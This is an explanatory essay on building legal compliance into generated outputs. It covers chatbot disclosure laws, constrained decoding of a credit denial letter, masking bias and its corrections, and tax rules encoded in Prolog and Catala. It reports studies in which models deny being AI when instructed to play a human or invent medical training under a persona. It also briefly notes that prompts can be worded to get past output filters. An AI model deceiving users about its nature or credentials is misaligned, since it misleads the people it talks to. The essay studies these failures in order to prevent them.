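# Building legal compliance into generated outputs instead of checking them afterwards

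## What it means to build a legal requirement into an output

Software now produces many of the documents that the law regulates, such as tax assessments, letters refusing credit, reports of financial trades, and replies from chatbots. In post-hoc review, a person or a program checks the finished document, before or after anyone uses it. Compliance by construction aims to prevent unlawful documents from being produced at all. It uses a process that cannot produce anything forbidden by its encoding, which is a version of the legal rule that a computer can apply. How well this works depends on how closely the outputs the encoding permits match those the law permits.

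### One duty, secured in three ways

Twelve US states have passed laws on companion chatbots, AI systems that hold ongoing and often personal conversations with a user. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in effect by September 2026, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026). California's statute, as reproduced by GovBuddy, requires an operator to issue "a clear and conspicuous notification" that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human.

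Before a model generates anything, an operator can train it to disclose that it is an AI or give it standing instructions to do so. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliably six text models disclose, using 20 phrasings of the question "are you an AI?" under different instructions. As plain helpful assistants, most of the models disclosed almost every time. An instruction to play a 20-year-old called Jane could bring the rate for most of them below 50%, and a further instruction never to admit being an AI brought all six below 1.5%. Even with a counter-instruction always to disclose when asked, the rate stayed under 25%. *RealityTest* (2026), a larger benchmark that uses questions written by people in 49 countries, found disclosure rates from 8% to 92% across 17 text models. The phrasing of the question accounted for more of the variation (26%) than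 the choice of model did (18%). Several of these models now have successors, and the rates may have improved, but some variation would remain because of the way these systems produce text.

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word from a fixed list of many thousands. At each step the model takes the text so far and computes a probability for every token on the list. The program that runs the model picks one, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until it picks a marker that ends the reply. So the probability of a whole reply is a product of the steps:

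P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training and instructions can make "I am human" very unlikely, but they generally leave its probability above zero. If one answer in a thousand is false, a service that answers a million such questions gives about a thousand false answers.

A constraint acts during generation. The program running the model can rule out tokens before the next one is chosen (constrained decoding), or it can supply tokens itself, so that every conversation opens with the same disclosure regardless of what the model would have written. Whether the disclosure appears then doesn't depend on training. This is harder if the operator wants the disclosure only when a user asks, because the program must first recognise the question. Only 31% of the responses in *RealityTest* asked directly; others tried something like "Can we video call?" The program would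 therefore not reliably recognise when to insert the disclosure, even though the insertion itself would be reliable.

The remaining option is to review the reply after the model has written it. A filter can replace an evasive reply before the user sees it. Gausen and colleagues point out that developers can update such a filter quickly, without retraining the model, but that attackers can word their prompts to get past it. A court may also review the reply much later, since the California law lets individuals sue for at least $1,000 in damages, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

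### Preventing a violation and punishing it

The forced sentence prevents a violation, while the lawsuit penalizes one afterwards, much as a turnstile stops passengers from boarding without paying while a ticket inspector fines those who get caught. Rich (2013), in *Should We Make Crime Impossible?*, describes this as the difference between telling people that they "shouldn't" do something and making it so that they "can't". Rich writes about government mandates, which he calls impossibility structures, but the distinction also applies to a firm's own software.

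BART, the rail operator of the San Francisco Bay Area, has used both inspectors and new gates to enforce fares. According to BART's *New Fare Gates & Station Hardening*, inspectors began checking for proof of payment in 2018. Axios, in *Study* (2025), reported that people paid only 6–12% of the resulting citations. BART has since installed 715 new fare gates. It reports that the share of riders who said they had witnessed fare evasion fell from a high of 25% in fiscal year 2024 to 10% in the most recent quarter. This is weak evidence that gates work better than inspectors, because it relies on what riders noticed and BART had also doubled its visible police presence in 2023.

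Turnstiles also make mistakes that an inspector could correct on the spot. In Pedestrian Observations' *Fare Evasion* (2019), a transit blogger describes jumping a Paris turnstile that had rejected a valid transfer ticket. Bloomberg Law's *Transit Systems in NYC and DC Crack Down on Turnstile Jumpers* quotes Washington's transit chief as saying of a gate that would stop all evasion, "that's called a wall". And people resent being stopped. In the 1970s, US regulators briefly required new cars to have an interlock that kept the engine from starting until the driver wore a seat belt. Rich recounts that Congress forbade the requirement after a public outcry. Some legal theorists object in principle. Hildebrandt argues in *Legal Protection by Design* that a "law" nobody can disobey is discipline or administration, not law.

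Prevention still leaves a need for punishment. Cheng (2006), in *Structural Laws and the Puzzle of Regulating Behavior*, imagines a post office that collects letters in open wicker baskets. Heavier penalties for theft would do little, because the police could never watch every basket. Steel boxes would end almost all casual theft, but a thief with an acetylene torch could still open one, so the criminal law would still be needed for such thieves.

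A text generator is easier to constrain than a mail thief because it cannot get around the constraint unless there is a bug or someone tampers with the system. However, the programmers can still define the constraint incorrectly.

### The outputs the law permits and the outputs the code permits

Let L be the set of outputs that the law permits in given circumstances, and C the set that the encoding of the law permits. Confining a generator to C guarantees compliance with the law only if every member of C is also in L (C ⊆ L).

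C and L can differ in two ways. Under-blocking occurs when the encoding permits an output that the law forbids, so part of C lies outside L. This breaks the guarantee. Over-blocking occurs when the encoding forbids an output that the law permits, so part of L lies outside C. The guarantee still holds, but the system is less useful. The rejected transfer ticket was an example of over-blocking, and the wall is the extreme case.

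Suppose a simplified version of the California duty requires a chatbot's first message to make clear that it is an AI. Suppose also that there are only 100 possible first messages, of which 60 comply. A programmer encodes the duty as "the message must contain the words *I am an AI*". Fifty messages pass this test, but only 45 of them comply. The other five contain the words but deny that the chatbot is an AI, as in "You may think I am an AI, but I'm not". The test also rejects 15 messages that do comply, such as "You are chatting with a computer program, not a person".

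| | Law permits | Law forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding permits | 45 | 5 (under-blocking) |
| Encoding forbids | 15 (over-blocking) | 35 |

Five of the 50 permitted opening messages are unlawful, but that count is a poor guide to the rate of violations because generators do not pick evenly. Even picking would make one in ten openings unlawful, while a model instructed to play a human might put most of its probability on those five.

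The programmer could instead permit a single approved sentence. C then has one member, which lies inside L, so the guarantee holds, but the chatbot can never send the other 59 lawful messages. This restriction hardly matters for an opening notice, but it could be a serious problem for a letter that has to explain a particular decision to a particular person.

A mathematical proof can help with only part of this. Sileno (2024), in *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!*, observes that a formal system can guarantee valid conclusions from the rules and facts entered into it. The logic does not establish whether those were all the relevant rules and facts, or whether the legal language was translated correctly. Programmers may therefore be able to prove that their generator never leaves C, but they need a legal argument to show that C lies inside L.

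### Rules, standards and the vehicle in the park

How hard that argument is to make depends largely on how the legislature wrote the requirement. A rule, such as a 65 mph speed limit, fixes the test in advance, while a standard, such as a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves the test to judgment in each case. The California statute uses both. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, LegiScan's *CA SB243* sets a notification interval of "at least every three hours" in a continuing conversation, which a timer can handle. For everyone else, the duty depends on what a reasonable person would believe. The law firm Skadden noted in *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) that the statute does not clarify how to apply this test, and suggested that companies may want to give the notice even where they think many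 consumers would realise they are not talking to a human.

A firm that cannot locate the edge of L picks a C well inside it and accepts blocking some lawful outputs. Lawmakers sometimes write this trade-off into the statute. California's Senate Bill 1119, signed in September 2026, requires operators either to determine every user's age or to apply the protections for minors to everyone (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). An operator that chooses the second option doesn't need to know which users are children, but its adult users are also subject to safeguards designed for children.

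Even a rule with a number in it contains ordinary words whose application can be unclear. For example, people may disagree about whether a conversation "continues" if the user breaks off for dinner and comes back. The best-known treatment of such doubts is by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958) imagines a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into the public park. The rule plainly excludes a car, but it is less clear whether it excludes bicycles, roller skates, toy automobiles or aeroplanes. Hart argues that a general word must have "a core of settled meaning", standard instances about which nobody is in doubt, or people could not use it to communicate rules. Around the core lies a penumbra of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard instances and lack others. Deduction cannot settle these cases, because the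 doubt is about whether the word applies, so someone has to take responsibility for deciding.

This feature of legal terms, that their application to some cases is not settled in advance, is usually called open texture. It complicates the two-set picture in the table above, where each of the 100 messages was definitely lawful or definitely not. Nobody can say which column a message in the penumbra ("Beep boop, how can I help?") belongs in until a court or regulator decides. The program has to permit or block the message before then, so whoever writes the encoding makes a provisional decision on every doubtful case, sometimes without noticing. Since Fuller's reply to Hart, *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), theorists have argued over how far the settled core extends.

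### Form, truth and purpose

Legal requirements also differ in whether they concern an output's form, its truth, or its effect or purpose, and this difference affects encoding at least as much as vagueness does. Each case below, beginning with a credit denial letter, is tested on all three.

A requirement concerns form if a program can decide from the text alone whether an output belongs to C. For example, it can check whether a message contains a prescribed sentence or whether a report has an entry in every field.

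Whether a statement is true depends on facts outside the text. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025), an audit of sixteen models over 19,200 responses, includes replies to the question "How did you acquire your knowledge?" in which models with a medical persona described medical school and surgical residencies they never had. A real surgeon could truthfully give the same answer word for word, so a constraint on wording cannot separate the true answer from the false one. A program can protect truth only by drawing the statement from a record, and only as far as the record is right. Even a notice as simple as "You are talking to an AI" becomes false when a human employee takes over the chat.

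Effect and purpose depend even less on the text itself. Whether a notice is "conspicuous", and whether a reasonable person would be misled, depends on readers. Gausen and colleagues reproduce the labels on two chatbot services, Claude and Character.AI, and note that the font is small and that such labels become less effective as users get used to them. A user may not take in such a label even if it is true and correct in form. The same words can also serve different purposes. A chatbot that keeps to a human persona may be part of a game the user chose to play or part of a romance scam.

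Some legal duties do not concern outputs. California requires chatbot operators to publish on their websites their protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and constraining the chatbot's replies cannot fulfill that duty. Such duties may make up a large part of the law. *BMMS* (2026), a method for measuring whether language models comply with written policies, extracted 1,003 obligations from eleven public documents and accepted 48.8% of them for testing on model outputs. The share was 68.0% for AI developers' own specifications, 32.3% for statutes on AI transparency, and 25.4% for rules on the conduct of financial firms.

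## Constrained decoding: a credit denial letter

A US lender that denies an application for credit generally has to send the applicant a notice. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), requires the notice to state the action the lender took, the lender's name and address, the protections of the Act, and the name and address of the federal agency that oversees the lender's compliance (Consumer Financial Protection Bureau [CFPB], *§ 1002.9 Notifications*). The notice must also give specific reasons for the denial or tell the applicant how to request them. Amendments to Regulation B took effect on July 21, 2026, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2026), but they concern other matters, such as disparate impact.

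### A grammar for the letter

Much of the notice is fixed text, so a programmer can write a grammar that formally defines which strings are well formed. In the grammar below, quotation marks enclose literal text, a vertical bar means "or", and square brackets enclose an optional part. Names in capitals stand for fixed text that the programmer copies in once for each lender.

```
letter  = action reasons notice lender
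action  = "We cannot approve your application for " product ". "
product = "a credit card" | "a car loan" | "a personal loan"
reasons = "Principal reasons: " reason ["; " reason]
          ["; " reason] ["; " reason] ". "
reason  = "length of employment" | "length of residence"
        | "credit application incomplete" | "bankruptcy"
        | ... | "other: " text
text    = 1 to 150 letters and spaces
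notice  = ECOA_PARAGRAPH AGENCY_NAME_AND_ADDRESS ". "
lender  = LENDER_NAME_AND_ADDRESS
```

The reasons come from a sample form in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, which has a checklist of 23 reasons and a line for any other.

A generator confined to this grammar cannot leave out the ECOA paragraph, the agency's name or the reasons. The grammar also blocks some lawful letters, since the regulation accepts any paragraph "substantially similar" to the official one, but that does no harm here. The limit of four reasons is riskier, because the CFPB sets no maximum in its commentary. It advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, but it also forbids a lender that uses a scoring system to leave out any principal reason. If a denial had five principal reasons, the letter could include them all only by combining two in the "other" field.

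The grammar's main weakness is that it does not ensure the stated reasons are true. It permits all 10,902 combinations of one to four reasons from a list of 23 for every applicant. The regulation requires the reasons to be specific, to be the principal ones, and to accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. Ticking the closest item on the checklist does not comply. In the CFPB's example, a lender that looks only at references from banks should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". As with the chatbots that described attending medical school, the wording alone does not show whether the statement is true.

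The "other" field also lets through wording that the regulation expressly rejects, such as a statement that the applicant did not meet the lender's internal standards. The programmer could forbid that phrase but could hardly list every paraphrase of it.

A true reason may still be too vague to serve the purposes of the notice, which include helping applicants improve their credit and exposing discrimination. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) considered an algorithm that rejects an applicant because of their profession. CFPB thought that "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", an item on its own checklist, would probably not satisfy the rule, even if the lender saw the profession as a sign of future income. The circular was one of 67 documents that CFPB withdrew in May 2025, according to the accounting firm Forvis Mazars (2025), but the regulation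 itself still requires specific and accurate reasons.

### How a program enforces the grammar

The program first compiles the grammar into an automaton, a set of states joined by labelled arrows. The automaton starts in one state, reads a string symbol by symbol and follows the matching arrow each time. It accepts the string if it finishes in a state marked as final. Koo, Liu and He (2024), in *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding*, describe how to use such an automaton to constrain a language model. At each step:

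1. The model computes its token probabilities as usual.
2. The program looks up which tokens have an arrow out of the current state and sets the probability of all the others to zero. This is called masking.
3. The program divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, Z, so that they add up to one again.
4. It samples a token from them and moves the automaton along that token's arrow.

Suppose that after "length of" the model gives "time" a probability of 0.6, "employment" 0.3 and "residence" 0.1. The grammar has no reason that begins "length of time", so the program removes it and divides the others by 0.4. "Employment" now has a probability of 0.75 and "residence" 0.25. (Watermarks for generated text and filters on copied passages can intervene at the same point in the process.)

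The programmer writes the grammar in characters, but the model produces tokens, and token boundaries often don't match the grammar's. In the code `x="bar"`, for instance, one token may cover the equals sign and the opening quotation mark, while two others split the word "bar". Forcing the model to use tokens that match the grammar's units can harm quality. Koo and colleagues instead build a transducer, which reads tokens and outputs their characters. They combine it with the character automaton to produce a new automaton that reads tokens directly and permits any token whose characters all fit, even if the token crosses a boundary in the grammar. They prove that the construction is correct, and it compiled constraints about 7,000 times faster than an earlier system.

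The letter's grammar is regular, which means that an automaton with a finite number of states can recognise it. The automaton's only memory is its current state, so a simple-sounding rule can require many states. For example, the grammar above permits a repeated reason, such as "bankruptcy; bankruptcy". To prevent repeats while allowing the reasons in any order, the automaton would need to distinguish 2,048 sets of up to three reasons that might already have appeared. If the programmer requires the reasons to follow the order of the checklist, the automaton needs to track only the last reason and how many have appeared.

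Recognising structures that nest to any depth, such as brackets within brackets, requires unlimited memory. A context-free grammar can describe these structures, and a push-down automaton can recognise them by keeping a stack of open brackets. Koo and colleagues extend their method to a class of these grammars that covers the syntax of most programming languages. But *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) points out that neither kind of automaton can handle rules that depend on context, such as requiring a program to define a variable before using it.

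### Speed and coverage

Masking used to slow generation noticeably, because the program has to sort more than 100,000 tokens into permitted and forbidden at every step. Current engines do most of this work in advance or alongside the model's computation. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compiled grammars for calls to software tools in about 10 milliseconds, compared with more than a second for the engine's previous version. Total response time was within 6% of that for unconstrained generation.

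Constraints can save time. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) reports 6 to 10 milliseconds per token with the Guidance engine, against 15 to 17 for the same model without constraints. When the grammar leaves only one possible continuation, Guidance inserts it without running the model, and most of a credit denial letter is fixed text of this kind. Grammars for whole programming languages are still difficult. In *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression* (2026), the XGrammar-2 engine failed to finish one such task within 24 hours when generating 16 outputs at a time. Compressing the set of tokens the engine had to consider made two of the models about 75 times faster in batches of eight.

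An engine may also enforce something other than the grammar the programmer wrote. Geng and colleagues tested six engines on about 10,000 real specifications in JSON Schema, a widely used language for describing structured data. They also ran four of the engines on an official test suite with 45 categories of features. XGrammar permitted at least one invalid output in 38 categories, and Guidance in one. Two other engines mostly failed to compile the specification. OpenAI's system accepted only 9% of the specifications in a hard set, but every output it produced for those was valid. These figures date from January 2025, and the engines have changed since. If a lender's engine silently ignores part of a grammar, it will under-block even when the grammar is correct, so it makes sense to check each finished letter against the grammar as well.

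Masking can also fail because most systems cap the length of an output, and a model can keep adding permitted tokens until it reaches the cap without completing a valid string. If the "other" field had no length limit, the letter could break off before the ECOA paragraph. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, found that about 5% of function calls in JSON format broke the constraint under ordinary masking. When they also masked every token after which the output could no longer finish within the cap, all outputs complied. This made generation 10% slower than with no constraint, while ordinary masking made it 8% slower.

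### Masking changes the odds

Even when every letter fits the grammar, masking changes how often each letter appears. Suppose the model begins a reason with "credit" 90% of the time, usually to write "credit score too low". A failing score is not a sufficient reason under the regulation, so the programmer has left it out of the grammar. The only permitted reason that starts with "credit" is "credit application incomplete", and the model would continue that way just 1% of the time. The other 10% of the time, the model begins with "length", and nine times out of ten it continues with "length of employment", which the grammar permits.

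Masking checks only whether a valid ending exists. "Credit" has one, so it keeps its probability of 90%, and the mask then forces the rest of the phrase. As a result, nine letters in ten state that the application was incomplete. If the model had written freely and the lender had kept only the valid letters, about one in eleven would have stated this.

| Opening | Model's probability | Chance of a valid ending | Both together | Share under masking | Share among valid outputs |
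|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "credit" | 0.9 | 1% | 0.009 | 90% | 9.1% |
| "length" | 0.1 | 90% | 0.090 | 10% | 90.9% |

To put this generally, let P(x) be the probability that the unconstrained model writes x, and P(C) the probability that it writes something the grammar permits. For any permitted x, the true conditional probability is

P(x | C) = P(x) / P(C)

Masking divides by Z at every step, so it produces x with probability

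Q(x) = P(x) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

P(C) is the same for all outputs, but the product of the Zs depends on the path. The product is 0.01 for "credit application incomplete" and 0.9 for "length of employment". Masking therefore makes the false claim about an incomplete application 100 times as likely as it was in the unconstrained model, but "length of employment" only 1.1 times as likely. To avoid this distortion, the program would have to weight each token by the chance that the model would produce a valid output if it continued from that token without masking.

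### Correcting the distortion

The simplest correction is to review finished drafts. The program lets the model write freely, checks the draft against the grammar, and discards it and tries again if it fails. This is rejection sampling. The probability that the first accepted draft is x is

P(x) + (1 − P(C)) P(x) + (1 − P(C))² P(x) + … = P(x) / P(C)

which is exactly the conditional probability. Rejection sampling uses post-hoc review, and yet it permits the same set of letters as masking does, because both apply the same grammar and neither releases anything outside it. If the lender never sends a rejected draft, the whole loop is also compliance by construction. Here constraint and review differ in cost, and not in what they permit.

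On average the program needs 1/P(C) drafts, which is about ten in the example but can be far more. For a 300-token letter, if the model had a 99% chance of staying within the grammar at each token, about one draft in 20 would pass. If the chance were 95%, only about one in five million would.

Grammar-aligned decoding (Park et al., 2024) aims for the same distribution with less waste. It begins like masking, by treating every permitted token as certain to lead to a valid output. It then lowers these estimates as it samples and measures how much probability the mask removes. After one draft that begins with "credit", the program has recorded that only 1% of that branch survives. It weighs 0.9 × 0.01 against 0.1 × 1 and next picks "credit" 8% of the time. Once it has tried "length" too, the figure settles at the correct 9%. Real grammars have far too many branches to explore them all. In *The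 Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) note that exact sampling from this distribution is intractable, so practical methods approximate it.

One such approximation, sequential Monte Carlo, writes many drafts in parallel. At each step, the program extends every draft by one token and weights it. In the basic version, the weight is the share of probability that survived the mask. The program then redraws the set in proportion to the weights, which duplicates high-weight drafts and drops low-weight ones. Out of 100 drafts in the example, about 90 begin with "credit" and have a weight of 0.01 each, and 10 begin with "length" and have a weight of 0.9 each. The "credit" drafts therefore have 0.9 of the total weight of 9.9, or about 9%, which is the correct share. With only four drafts, however, there is a 66% chance that all four begin with "credit", and weighting cannot correct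 the proportions without any "length" drafts.

Dang and colleagues reduce the number of drafts needed by training a hidden Markov model, a much simpler statistical model, to imitate the language model and estimate how likely each partial draft is to end validly. On a test of function calls, a single masked draft was right 66.4% of the time. Sequential Monte Carlo with 16 drafts raised this to 69.7%, and adding the hidden Markov model raised it to 71.6%. The largest version was ten times slower than unconstrained generation. On database queries, the added model made a single draft worse (56.2% correct against 59.8%) but helped with eight drafts (69.1% against 67.2%). So the corrections work, but the distortion seems to have lowered accuracy on these tasks by only a few percentage points. It could lower a lender's accuracy much more if the model's most probable opening led to a false reason,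 as in the example.

### Do format constraints make answers worse?

Researchers disagree about this, partly because requiring a format involves both describing it in the prompt and enforcing it with the mask. Lee and colleagues measured the effects of these two steps separately on ten models, using mathematics, science, logic and writing tasks. In six open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download), asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and masking lowered it by another 1.6. Three of the four commercial models lost little or nothing when the prompt only asked for a format, but one of those three, GPT-5.4-nano, lost 59 points in mathematics when its provider's system enforced XML. The open models recovered most of the loss when they answered freely first and converted the answer to the required format in a second pass.

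Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that masking cannot lower the probability of a correct answer, as long as the constraint permits that answer and the prompt and preceding reasoning stay the same. This follows because the formula for Q(x) divides P(x) by numbers no greater than one, which cannot make it smaller. In their experiments with open models, masking matched or beat unconstrained generation whenever the prompt and format were the same.

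This is consistent with the distortion described above. In the credit example, masking raises the probability of "length of employment" from 9% to 10%, as the theorem requires, but it also raises the probability of "credit application incomplete" from 0.9% to 90%. The theorem's baseline is an unconstrained model, and in this example about 90% of that model's drafts fail the grammar and count as wrong. On a benchmark, an unusable answer and a false one lose the same credit. A lender would much rather have the unusable one, because a program can discard it before anyone receives it, whereas a well-formed letter with a false reason would be sent.

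Masking lowered accuracy in some tests, in one case by a large margin. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, while masking lowered it by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b (a noisy figure) and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. Yet Geng and colleagues had found that masking raised the score of a version of the same Llama model on school mathematics problems from 80.1% to as much as 83.8%, using a format with a reasoning field before the answer field. The effect probably depends on the format, the prompt and the engine as much as on the model, so a lender would have to measure it on its own letters. Smaller models may be at more risk. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that they often need to write out intermediate steps, and that a rigid format can leave no suitable place for them, resulting in a wrong answer that still fits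 the schema.

Over-blocking does more damage. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026), masking with a complete grammar improved the models' code, but an incomplete grammar reduced the share of working programs by up to 97%. Some omissions, such as comments, did no harm because a program can run without them. A harmful omission in a credit letter would be a list of reasons that lacked the real reason for the denial and had no "other" field. The mask would then steer the model to a false reason in every letter to that applicant.

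A complete grammar also doesn't make the model do what the task requires. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) reports that five small models produced valid outputs between 79% and 100% of the time without masking, and 100% of the time with it. Masking fixed missing fields and numbers written as text, but not cases where the model misunderstood the instruction and left out a step.

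### Constraints on meaning

A program can enforce some requirements that go beyond syntax. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that constrains the structure a text represents. One example is a request for a sum of odd numbers whose total is even. A model that has written "1+2" can still reach a correct answer, because more digits may follow, as in "1+221". If the next token is another plus sign, the 2 remains an even number in the sum, and no continuation will satisfy the request.

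To detect this, ChopChop first builds a finite description of every expression that could begin with the text so far, even if there are infinitely many. It then applies functions called pruners, which remove the expressions that break a rule. In the example, one pruner removes expressions that contain an even number, and another removes those with an odd total. ChopChop then checks whether any expression is left. If none is, the model has to pick a different token. Nagy and colleagues used ChopChop on part of the programming language TypeScript to enforce type safety, which rules out errors such as using a word where the program needs a number. They also used it to generate programs equivalent to a given one. In both cases, the models satisfied the requirements more often than with constraints on syntax alone.

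Whether any acceptable expression is left is undecidable in general, meaning no algorithm can answer correctly in every case, even when checking a single finished program is easy. Pruners therefore have to approximate, and they may keep too much and let the model start an output that has no valid ending, or remove too much and block acceptable outputs. Review has an advantage here because a rejection sampler needs only a test for finished outputs.

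A constraint on meaning could stop a credit letter from giving the same reason twice. If the letter also made a counteroffer, such a constraint could require the instalments to add up to the stated total. These checks compare one part of the letter with another, so they cannot show whether a stated reason was the real one.

### Taking the reasons from the record

To be accurate, the reasons have to come from the lender's record of the decision. In one method that the CFPB describes as acceptable for credit scoring systems, the lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark, and reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. Suppose an applicant got 10 points for length of employment, 15 for bank references and 20 for length of residence, and the averages were 35, 30 and 25. The shortfalls are 25, 15 and 5, so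 a lender that reports the two largest would give length of employment and insufficient bank references as the reasons.

A program can do this calculation and write a grammar for this applicant that permits only those two reasons, so the language model no longer influences them. In effect, the lender is filling in a template from a database, using a table that links each factor to a phrase. Somebody has to write that table and decide, for example, whether "length of employment" fairly describes a factor that measures gaps between jobs.

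Some decisions leave no such record. A complex model may not award separate points for each factor, so the lender needs another way to work out which factors mattered most. When a loan officer decides, the reasons must relate to what the officer reviewed in the applicant's file, and a program can use only what the officer wrote down. Some lenders combine scoring with an officer's judgment. If the applicant passes the scoring stage but the officer refuses the loan, the reasons must come from the officer's review, even if the score covered the same factors.

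The regulation lets a lender leave the reasons out of the first letter and tell applicants that they may request them. A grammar can guarantee almost everything in such a letter. But if an applicant asks for the reasons within 60 days, the lender has 30 days to provide them, and that statement must be as specific and accurate as reasons in the first letter would have had to be.

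## Taxes and benefits computed from encoded law: France and Australia

A lender can write many lawful letters to the same applicant, but tax law usually leaves only one correct amount for a taxpayer to pay once the facts are known. L then has a single member, and so does C, because a program computes one answer. If the two differ, the encoding both under-blocks and over-blocks, since it permits the wrong figure and forbids the right one. A tax authority therefore can't avoid errors by choosing a C well inside L, as a chatbot operator can, and has to reproduce the statute's calculation, including every exception.

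### Citizenship as a logic program

In 1986 Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues published an encoding of the British Nationality Act, the statute that determines who is a British citizen. They wrote it in Prolog, a language in which a program consists of logical rules. One of the Act's main rules looks roughly like this:

```
X is a British citizen if
    X was born in the UK after the Act took effect, and
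    Y is a parent of X, and
    Y was a British citizen, or settled in the UK, when X was born
```

Prolog answers a question about a particular person by starting from the conclusion and looking for facts that satisfy each condition. If another rule defines a condition, such as being "settled", Prolog works through that rule in the same way.

Exceptions were harder to encode. If someone finds a newborn baby abandoned in the UK, the Act presumes that the baby was born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". The baby is therefore treated as a citizen, but that conclusion may have to be withdrawn if somebody traces the parents. Classical logic doesn't allow this because it is monotonic, meaning that new facts can add conclusions but never remove any. Legal rules are often defeasible, meaning that their conclusions hold unless an exception applies. Grimmelmann (2022) explains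 in *Programming Languages and Law* that expressing such rules in a language like Prolog can require cumbersome workarounds. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) report in *Catala* that Sergot's team recognised this problem in the provision on abandoned infants. They add that logic programming never caught on in the large organisations that run legal software, partly because law is hard to translate into code and lawyers and programmers work so far apart.

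### Default logic and the sale of a home

Catala is a programming language that Merigoux and colleagues designed, with advice from lawyers, around general rules and their exceptions. A programmer copies a paragraph of the statute into a file and writes the code for it directly underneath, ideally working alongside a lawyer. Statutes usually put the general rule first and the exceptions later, sometimes pages later, whereas most programs test for the special cases first. Catala lets the programmer keep the statute's order, and its compiler works out the order of the calculations.

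Merigoux and colleagues demonstrate the language on section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code, which exempts some of the profit people make when they sell their home. Paragraph (a) excludes the gain from taxable income if the seller owned the home, and used it as a principal residence, for at least two of the five years before the sale. Paragraph (b)(1) caps the exclusion at $250,000, and (b)(2)(A) raises the cap to $500,000 for certain joint returns by married couples. With the statute's wording shortened, the code for the cap looks like this:

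```
(b)(1) The excluded gain shall not exceed $250,000.

    definition gain_cap equals $250,000

(b)(2)(A) For certain joint returns, read $500,000 instead.

    exception definition gain_cap
      under condition paragraph_A_applies
      consequence equals $500,000
```

The compiler combines these two pieces into a default term, which has the form

⟨ exceptions | condition :− value ⟩

For the cap, the term is

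⟨ ⟨ | paragraph A applies :− $500,000 ⟩ | true :− $250,000 ⟩

The program evaluates a default term as follows:

1. It evaluates all the exceptions.
2. If exactly one of them yields a value, that value is the result.
3. If none does, the program checks the condition. If the condition is true, the result is the value after it, and if it is false, the result is empty.
4. If two or more exceptions yield values, the program stops with an error.

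Suppose a single woman sells her home at a gain of $300,000 and meets both two-year tests. Paragraph A concerns joint returns, so the inner term is empty. The outer term's condition is always true, so the cap is $250,000 and $50,000 of her gain is taxable. Now suppose a married couple has the same gain and files jointly. Paragraph A applies if at least one spouse meets the ownership test, both meet the residence test, and neither has claimed the exclusion on another sale in the previous two years. If they meet these conditions, the exception overrides the base rule and raises the cap to $500,000, so none of the gain is taxable.

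If the husband lived in the house for long enough but his wife did not, paragraph (b)(2)(B) applies. It sets the couple's cap at the sum of what each spouse would get if they were not married. The husband would get $250,000 and his wife nothing, so $50,000 is taxable again. The program therefore has to run the rule for single people twice, once for each spouse, inside the rule for couples. The provision for widows and widowers allows a cap of $500,000 on a sale within two years of the spouse's death if the couple met the requirements of paragraph A immediately before the death, so the program has to evaluate paragraph A as of an earlier date.

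| Seller, with a gain of $300,000 | Cap | Taxable gain |
|---|---|---|
| Single, meets both tests | $250,000 | $50,000 |
| Joint return, paragraph A applies | $500,000 | $0 |
| Joint return, only one spouse lived there long enough | $250,000 + $0 | $50,000 |

The error in step 4 can expose a real question about the statute. A widow who sells the house in the year her husband died may be able to file a joint return for that year. If the programmer has written the rules for joint returns and surviving spouses as separate exceptions, both could apply. They set the same cap, but the 2021 version of Catala would still stop until someone stated which had priority. An ordinary program would apply whichever rule its author wrote first, and the choice might go unnoticed.

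Writing the code also forces smaller decisions. Paragraph (a) requires "2 years or more", but years differ in length, and Catala has no built-in unit for a year in this comparison. Merigoux and colleagues therefore had to enter a number of days, and they chose 730, following a Treasury regulation. They also had to decide whether the periods of ownership and residence must overlap, and concluded that they need not.

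### Who decides what a principal residence is

The code takes as input a list of periods during which the person used the property as their principal residence, adds up the days, and compares the total with 730. Somebody has to supply that list, because the code doesn't work out whether a house was someone's principal residence.

Most people can easily identify their principal residence, but a couple who divide their time between a house in Chicago and a cabin in Michigan may find it hard. Under Treasury regulations, the home where a taxpayer spends most of the year is ordinarily the principal one, but other factors are also relevant, such as where the taxpayer works, votes and banks. These factors can favor different homes. If the couple sell the cabin at a gain of $300,000, the whole gain is taxable if the cabin was a second home, and none of it may be if it was their principal residence.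 The program would calculate the tax correctly in either case, based on the answer they entered.

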